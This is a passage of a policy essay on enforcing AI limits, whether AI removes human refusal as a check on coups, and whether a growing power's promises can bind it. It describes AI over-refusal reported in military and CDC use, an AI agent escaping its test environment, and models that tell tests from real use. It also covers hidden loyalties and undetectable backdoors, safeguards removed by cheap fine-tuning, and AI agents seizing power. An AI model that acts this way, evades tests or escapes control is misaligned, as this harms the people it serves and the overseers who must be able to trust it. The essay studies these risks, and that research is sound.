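The technology is also not ready. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If the computing needed for a dangerous system kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of roughly 400 to 6,600 in that time. Production may also have spread to more companies by then.

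Scher and colleagues would slow that fall by banning some AI research, which would greatly widen the enforcer's job to include tracking thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such controls, but argue that a race would be worse because it could leave between one and ten people in charge of a superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer their treaty to a race, but it does not show that the controls would stay narrow.

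Destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them would allow a weaker enforcer. Scher and colleagues think a cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to intervene. They chose not to propose this because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Part of the dispute over AI could be settled by a search exercise in which one government hides a known number of chips and foreign inspectors try to find them. If they regularly found sites with 1,000 chips, unarmed inspection might work for years. If they missed sites with 50,000, any treaty would depend heavily on threats. It would also help to know how much a research ban would slow the decline in the computing needed to train dangerous AI, but nobody can measure that before trying a ban.

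The most useful question to answer about germ weapons is whether filters, vaccines and early warning could contain a release of any germ. If they could, most of the case for mass surveillance would disappear.

The force needed to stop probes depends on how fast the first ones could travel and whether latecomers could take back a star system that somebody else had settled. If taking it back took few resources, launching a probe would be reversible, and nobody would need a fleet of interceptors to prevent it.

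## Does AI free an enforcer from needing people?

Until now, people have had to supply whatever force an enforcer needs. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since the governed always have force on their side. He concluded that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", and he applied this even to tyrants. A Roman emperor could force his unarmed subjects to obey, but his guards followed him only while they thought that he had a right to rule or that obeying him was in their interest.

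The third premise of the guardian's dilemma is that an enforcer can turn its strength to other ends. If Hume is right, this is true only when the enforcer's own staff go along with those ends. An enforcer with machines that could do the work of soldiers and officials would no longer need their cooperation.

### Why officials refuse together

A soldier who disobeys alone usually goes to prison, so opinion restrains a ruler only if many people act on it at once. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models this problem. A ruler chooses a policy, which may be illegal, and many officials each decide how hard to work at carrying it out. Officials who carry out an illegal policy risk dismissal or prosecution by a later government if the ruler falls, but the ruler is less likely to fall if they all work hard. Each official therefore does best to work hard only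 if he expects his colleagues to.

In the paper's numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into a legal policy. An illegal one has two stable outcomes.

| What officials expect of colleagues | Effort | Chance of later punishment | How far past the law the ruler must want to go before he breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 1.88 | 3% | 0.12 |
| Foot-dragging | 0.59 | 84% | 1.41 |

The last column follows from the ruler's preferences. He loses one unit for each unit of distance between the policy and the one he wants, and gains one for each unit of effort. If he breaks the law expecting obedience, he loses only 0.12 in effort, compared with 1.41 if he expects foot-dragging. More than nine-tenths of the restraint in the second case comes from what officials expect of one another, and the rest comes from the threat of punishment.

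This restraint can work even if no citizen protests. Dragu and Polborn write that a ruler can weaken it by keeping illegal policies secret, writing vague emergency powers into the constitution, or appointing relatives and others who would suffer anyway if he fell. The model also implies that officials who think the ruler can never lose power have no punishment to fear, so they obey fully. An enforcer that looked permanent might therefore have a compliant human staff without using any machines.

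### Seoul, December 2024

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. One reason was that large non-violent campaigns won over soldiers and police. The largest had about a 60 per cent chance of causing defections in the security forces, a far higher chance than the smallest had. The figures can't show how often defections caused victory, since soldiers also abandon governments they think are about to fall.

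One night in South Korea shows more clearly how refusal works. At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and an army decree banned political activity. The National Assembly could end martial law by a majority vote, so Yoon's plan depended on stopping its members from meeting. An officer who controlled the airspace over the capital delayed the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. The special forces' commander later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. The commander did not comply. A colonel in the capital's garrison told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law.

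When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the vote to citizens who had resisted the troops and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) says that the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The officers also had good reason to fear later punishment. In 1996, South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents, both generals, over a 1979 coup and the killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980.

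Few of these officers openly mutinied. They asked questions, waited, or did less than they were told. A computer that approved any correctly formatted flight request would have let the helicopters through at once.

### Replacing the people who refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many people to fight, plan, administer and keep quiet, and any of them may refuse or inform on the plotters. AI systems that could do this work would let a very small group attempt a coup. Their report describes three routes.

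A head of state could openly order that military AI be built to obey him personally, perhaps on the pretext of an emergency. Alternatively, an AI developer could hide a loyalty in systems it sells to the armed forces. Because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a compromised system could pass that loyalty on. A third possibility is that a few people control systems much better than anyone else's and use them to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons. All three routes could work with AI that functions properly but obeys the wrong person.

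A ruler might not have to replace many people with machines. Dragu and Polborn did not consider machines, but their example gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose machines do 12 per cent of the work, always at full effort. They make the ruler a little more secure, so the human officials have less to fear and work a little harder, which makes him more secure still. With the example's figures, foot-dragging is no longer a stable outcome, and the officials' effort rises from 0.59 to 1.89. The 12 per cent depends on illustrative figures, but partial automation would weaken refusal in the same way wherever officials' willingness to refuse depends on their colleagues' willingness.

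Machines would still need technicians, electricity and spare parts. But a ruler could pay and watch a few thousand technicians much more easily than an army of half a million.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is now reorganising part of its armed forces around such machines. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal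 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

A new command does not by itself reduce the number of people who can refuse orders. Many drones need operators and maintenance crews, and the services' separate components might add more people. How much force one person can direct matters more than how the Pentagon arranges its staff. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive currently governs American autonomous weapons, and that the department could rescind it at any time.

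### The Pentagon and Anthropic

If soldiers no longer have to agree, the company that supplies the AI might still refuse. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was an early test. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used special government versions of Claude since March 2025 under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance.

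At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws.

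The courts have disagreed about the designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the government had abandoned its main security argument, which was that Anthropic kept secret access to models already in use. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

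On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 20 November 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

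The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. However, a supplier that refuses withholds only its own AI, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

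Whoever was legally right, the dispute suggests that a supplier's refusal restrains a government less than a soldier's does. Anthropic's bans on two uses of Claude were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude, so the bans depended on the Pentagon's good faith, much as Madison's parchment barriers depended on the good faith of those in power. A government with several suppliers can also turn to the most obliging one.

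### Training machines to refuse

A more direct substitute would be AI that refuses unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues warn of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and will break the law for them. They propose that developers train AI agents to refuse illegal actions, and that the law impose duties on the agents directly, as it does on human officials. They consider this most urgent for AI that exercises government power. Forethought supports the idea but lists open questions, including which laws the agents should follow and how they should decide whether an action would probably break one.

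Legality is also an incomplete test, because a ruler with enough votes can change the law, as Orbán did in Hungary. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, relies on legitimacy instead. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and instructs it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, the resulting power remains accountable and the people seeking it act openly. These criteria can rule out some power grabs that are legal, but they leave the machine to make a judgement on which people often disagree. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, not to every specialised one.

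Trained refusal has one large advantage over human refusal. If an AI reliably refuses to fire on a parliament, a whole force made up of its copies will refuse. Officials in Dragu and Polborn's model obey largely because each expects the others to, but copies of one AI do not have to guess what the others will do, and they have no careers or families to protect.

The same uniformity is dangerous if the training fails. If a coup needs ten units and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing, all ten obey only 11 per cent of the time. If the units are copies of one model that all decide the same way, with the same chance of refusing, all ten obey 80 per cent of the time.

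Whoever controls a model can retrain it much faster than a ruler could retrain an army of people. In 2023 the computer scientist Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, by training it further on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Later models may resist such tampering better, but a ruler who holds a model's weights could spend far more on retraining it.

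The appeals court's worry about models that stop working also deserves an answer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Even a very low error rate would cause trouble in an army. If one order in 10,000 is unlawful and a model wrongly refuses one lawful order in 1,000, about ten of every eleven refusals will be mistakes. Commanders would soon demand a way to override refusals, which a plotter could then use. A mistaken refusal by a guardian of deliberation could also let a probe escape.

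Forethought's policy list therefore adds safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement. Congress could limit how much autonomous force one person may command, require several people to authorise its use, and restrict where the weapons can operate. Agencies would log their use of AI, and software would report suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. AI agents leave much fuller records than human conspirators, so oversight could in some ways improve. But these rules restore the need for people only by law, and a ruler who already controls the machines might ignore the law. The rules are most useful while soldiers and officials can still refuse to help remove them.

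### Machines with goals of their own

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a ruler with an AI army would be as secure as these arguments imply. They point out that AI agents may have their own goals, which would bring them into conflict with the leaders they serve. Agents with little wealth, for example, might want a government that redistributes it. A ruler would then have to bargain with the machines, much as earlier rulers did with their soldiers and subjects. Hume's principle would still hold, but the ruler would depend on the opinions of machines instead of guards.

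The possibility that AI agents would overthrow the ruler they serve is a reason to doubt that any human ruler could make himself permanently safe, but it is much less comforting for the rest of humanity. Roman guards sometimes removed an emperor and sold his office to the next one, but AI agents that overthrew a ruler for their own purposes would become the enforcer themselves and have no particular reason to care what people concluded in a long reflection. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, an online version of the report by Davidson and his colleagues, argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for AI with other goals to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it.

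Goldstein and Salib propose giving AI agents with private goals legal rights and duties, so that they gain more from obeying the law than from breaking it. That might work while many agents and people can punish an offender, but it would do little to restrain agents that already had overwhelming force.

### How to test whether a refusal is reliable

Forethought considers current tests of an AI system's lawfulness insufficient. A model's refusal to help with a request for a "coup" is very weak evidence, because a real plotter would not use that word. In Seoul, the helicopter request included no stated purpose. A better test would rebuild the orders from real coups and emergencies, including the misleading reasons commanders gave, and mix them with similar lawful orders. It would split some plots into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of the model. Testers would count both the unlawful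 orders the model obeyed and the lawful ones it refused.

The model should not be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use, because a model that refuses only when it detects signs of a test would pass and then obey the plotter. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often make this distinction, though not as well as people could.

Ruling out rare failures also takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a model obeys fewer than one unlawful order in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 varied trials without a failure. Even that rate may be too high. A plotter with a private copy could try 1,000 versions of an order, and if each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of working, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would work. A human officer would remember the first attempt and might report it.

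The most demanding test would give a skilled team the model's weights, a government's budget and several months to remove the trained refusal without making the model less useful militarily. If such teams kept failing, the refusal would be a real obstacle to a ruler who owned the machines, but if they succeeded within days, it would protect people only from those who could not retrain the model. Outside inspectors would also have to confirm that the weapons were running the model that had passed, and check again after every update.

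## Can early promises bind a growing power?

Outside inspectors can check an enforcer's machines only while the enforcer has some reason to let them in. People have the most influence over the enforcer at the start, when it still needs their money, chips and consent. They could use that influence to get it to promise, for example, to accept inspection or to stand down on a fixed date. But the enforcer may later become too powerful for anyone to hold it to those promises.

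### Contracts with nobody to enforce them

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on whatever arrangement produces the most, whoever holds the rights at first. If this were true of politics, no ruler would ruin his country, because his subjects could pay him to govern well and everyone would gain. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why such deals often fail. They depend on enforceable contracts, but the state enforces most contracts, so nobody can enforce one against whoever controls the state.

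A ruler who gives up power in return for a pension or immunity can no longer make his former subjects keep their side of the deal. General Augusto Pinochet left Chile's presidency in 1990 protected by an amnesty, and later became a senator for life. British police arrested him in London in 1998, and Chile's Supreme Court removed his immunity two years later. An enforcer due to stand down after a long reflection might remember such cases and stay in power.

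Acemoglu accepts that reputation can partly replace enforcement, since a ruler who breaks his word loses future cooperation. As with Weingast's self-enforcing limit, this works only while that cooperation is worth more to the ruler than what he could seize today. In Acemoglu's model, a ruler may even need taxes that discourage investment, because higher output would tempt him to take everything. A long reflection has no such remedy, since leaving other star systems unsettled leaves all their resources available to seize.

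### From even odds to 90 per cent

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) analyses what happens when one party to a deal expects to become stronger. (He is not the Powell who studied coup-proofing.) Suppose A and B share 100 a year. Either can start a war, which would permanently destroy a fifth of the annual total and give the winner the rest.

| | A's chance of winning is 50% | A's chance of winning is 90% |
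|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of war to A | 40 | 72 |
| Yearly value of war to B | 40 | 8 |
| Shares for A that both prefer to war | 40 to 60 | 72 to 92 |

At even odds, an equal split suits both. Once A's chance of winning reaches 90 per cent, A would rather fight than accept 50, so B has to offer at least 72 and keep 28 at most. B will accept this because fighting is now worth only 8 to B.

B can foresee this from the start. War now is worth 40 a year, while peace will soon bring 28 or less, so a patient B attacks while the odds are still even. Both would be better off if A could bind itself to the equal split. But both know that A's guarantee would be worthless once A was dominant, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. In general, if A's chance of winning will rise by Δ and war destroys a share d, a patient B fights now when

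Δ(1 − d) > d

With a rise of 40 percentage points, that means whenever war would destroy less than about 29 per cent.

The speed of the change also matters. Suppose B values each year's income 10 per cent less than the previous year's, which makes war now worth 400 in total. If A's chance of winning jumps to 90 per cent after one year, the most A can credibly offer is the full 100 in the first year and 28 a year afterwards. That is worth 352, so B fights. If A's chance rises to 70 per cent first and to 90 a year later, A can credibly offer the full 100 in each of the first two years. B's total is then about 417, which is enough to keep the peace. A rapid jump from AGI to superintelligence would leave little time for such payments.

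However, A can break its promise without causing a war. Powell describes a model by James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that brings military strength. The stronger state demands a little more each year, but never enough to make the other fight, so the weaker state gradually loses its land. A coalition member that handed its data centres to a joint project one at a time could lose its independence in the same way.

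It might not help either for B to stay armed enough to hold A to the equal split. If the arms cost B 15 a year, B keeps only 35 of its 50, less than the 40 it could expect from war.

Growing powers have both broken and kept their promises. In an 1868 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Lakota and agreed that any transfer of the land would need the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. Prospectors found gold there in the 1870s, and Congress took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of about a tenth. In 1977 the United States promised to give Panama the canal by the end of 1999, and it did so on time, although Panama no longer had an army and could not have forced it to. Norms and reputation can therefore bind a much stronger party, at least when it gives up little by keeping its word. The canal was no longer vital to the United States, whereas gold and later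 the land itself drew settlers to the Black Hills, and the government wanted to please them.

### A promise built into a machine

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. AGI could therefore make a promise much harder to break.

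Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess how it applies to cases its drafters never imagined. The institution's founders could instead store an entire AGI designed to hold their values, and later officials could ask it about new cases. Copies in many places would protect it from accidents, and digital error correction from gradual corruption. If each of three copies of a digit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, a majority vote among them will be wrong about three times in a trillion.

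The institution would then have to pursue those goals. AGI systems could do all its work, so it would not depend on people with ambitions of their own. Experience might still change the systems' values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting the systems regularly, using fresh copies of the originals to decide hard cases, and taking a majority vote among copies with different experiences. A very cautious institution could also keep its systems away from any reasoning that might change their values, which at the extreme would mean halting progress in philosophy.

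Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. With uncontested military and economic power, it could store what it needed on several planets and watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or settling space without permission. On this account, little except a stronger alien civilisation or the end of usable resources could stop it.

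Finnveden and colleagues assume AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They also assume that people can solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Nobody has solved it, but they suspect that enough time and effort would. They further assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, which Goldstein and Salib doubt would happen. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it.

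This institution would prevent nearly the same things that a guardian of deliberation would have to prevent. Its founders could also build in limits. Finnveden and colleagues allow for goals that tell an institution when to stop, and for goals that only certain people can change. A guardian could therefore have orders to shut down on a fixed date, or when an agreed majority voted to end the reflection. It would keep this promise even if nobody could punish it, because it would have no goal that favored breaking it. Plato hoped to produce guardians like this through education.

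But a founder could just as easily name himself as the only person able to change the goals. His rule would then survive rebellions, and perhaps his own death. A guardian might reasonably keep its own systems' values fixed while people argued freely about philosophy. If it stopped people from arguing too, it would fail in another way, by ending the deliberation it was built to protect.

Building such a machine would concentrate most of the risk at the moment it takes power. The enforcer in the earlier comparison of Hobbes and Locke had a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of permanent abuse. Suppose a machine removed that yearly risk but might have the wrong goals from the start. For a deliberation of 200 years, the machine would be the better choice if the chance of wrong goals was below about 33 per cent. For 20 years, the chance would have to be below about 4 per cent.

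### Could the parties check its goals?

Some evidence is encouraging. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Parties to an agreement would therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer has. They would also face builders who were trying harder to deceive them than these researchers were.

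Testing a model's behaviour may never be enough. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, on standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its behaviour will find. The parties would do better to supervise the training, by agreeing on the data and code, using computers they could all inspect, and repeating parts of the training on their own machines.

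They would then need to know what values the agreed training would produce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good results, and notes that qualitative arguments still dominate this subject. Until developers can reliably predict their own model's values, they can't guarantee those values to a rival.

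The value of a clean inspection depends on how much the parties trusted each other beforehand. Suppose inspectors find nine in ten planted loyalties and never raise a false alarm. If there was a 10 per cent chance that the builder had planted one, a clean report cuts that chance to 1.1 per cent, which is low enough for the 20-year deliberation. If the chance was 50 per cent, it falls only to 9 per cent, which is too high. The parties also have to finish checking before the system becomes dominant, and be sure that nobody has a second system in reserve.

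### The promises now on offer

Current attempts to limit AI developers rely on ordinary promises. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that cheated. They did point to a costly act of restraint: in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its test environment.

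OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further that month. He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards, Mink reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had argued in an older essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. If that is still true, limits binding on every laboratory would need an enforcer much like the one in the guardian's dilemma.

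The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, though he acknowledges that they help competitors see where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

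Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, perplexity comes from the initial stage of training and misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a laboratory could worsen its score on purpose with almost no downside. Third, it would have reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that nobody intended. He would also track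 models' overall abilities, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress might continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did. If leading laboratories followed the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that laboratories could also use the time to find better training methods. Loosening the limit might then produce the kind of sudden jump that makes promises fail in Powell's model.

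Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the accord now has deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

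Companies' record on such pledges is mixed. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on promises made in 2023. The companies averaged just over half of the available points overall and 17 per cent on protecting model weights. The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they published.

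Promises between governments may be even harder to check. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. If their countries promised each other to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, neither could easily verify that the other was keeping its word, because an officer who approves every target a machine suggests is involved whether or not he thinks about it.

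| Limit | Strongest party it has to bind | Who could enforce it against that party |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposed thresholds | The leading laboratory | Its government, if it chose to; rivals could only start racing again |
| Kaplan's wider set of measures | The leading laboratory | The same, but with better warning |
| White House Accord | The leading signatory | The US government, through pressure or a new law |
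| A possible US–China agreement | Whichever country is ahead | The other country, while it can still retaliate or sabotage |

A government can solve the commitment problem between companies because it has authority over them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Legal force would make the companies' promises much more believable, but it would not bind the government itself, which refused to accept Anthropic's two limits on military use. Courts and voters may still restrain a government at home, but they cannot restrain it on behalf of another country.

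### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be whether a dominant power keeps a promise that goes against its interests, but by then nobody could correct a failure. Some evidence could come earlier. If a leading laboratory stopped at an agreed limit while a rival was close behind, and no government forced it to, voluntary promises would deserve more trust than Powell's model implies. Better measurements of how quickly a lead in AI turns into military strength would show how long the parties have to bargain.

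Rival governments could hold a contest to test whether inspectors can verify promises built into machines. One side's experts would build systems, some with hidden loyalties, and the other side's experts would look for those loyalties in the weights and training records. Parties who thought a system was as likely as not to have a hidden loyalty would need inspectors who missed fewer than about one in 24 hidden loyalties before relying on the system for the 20-year deliberation. If inspectors did this repeatedly against skilled opponents, a growing power could make a promise that others had good reason to believe. Otherwise, the others would have to stay strong enough to enforce the promise themselves.
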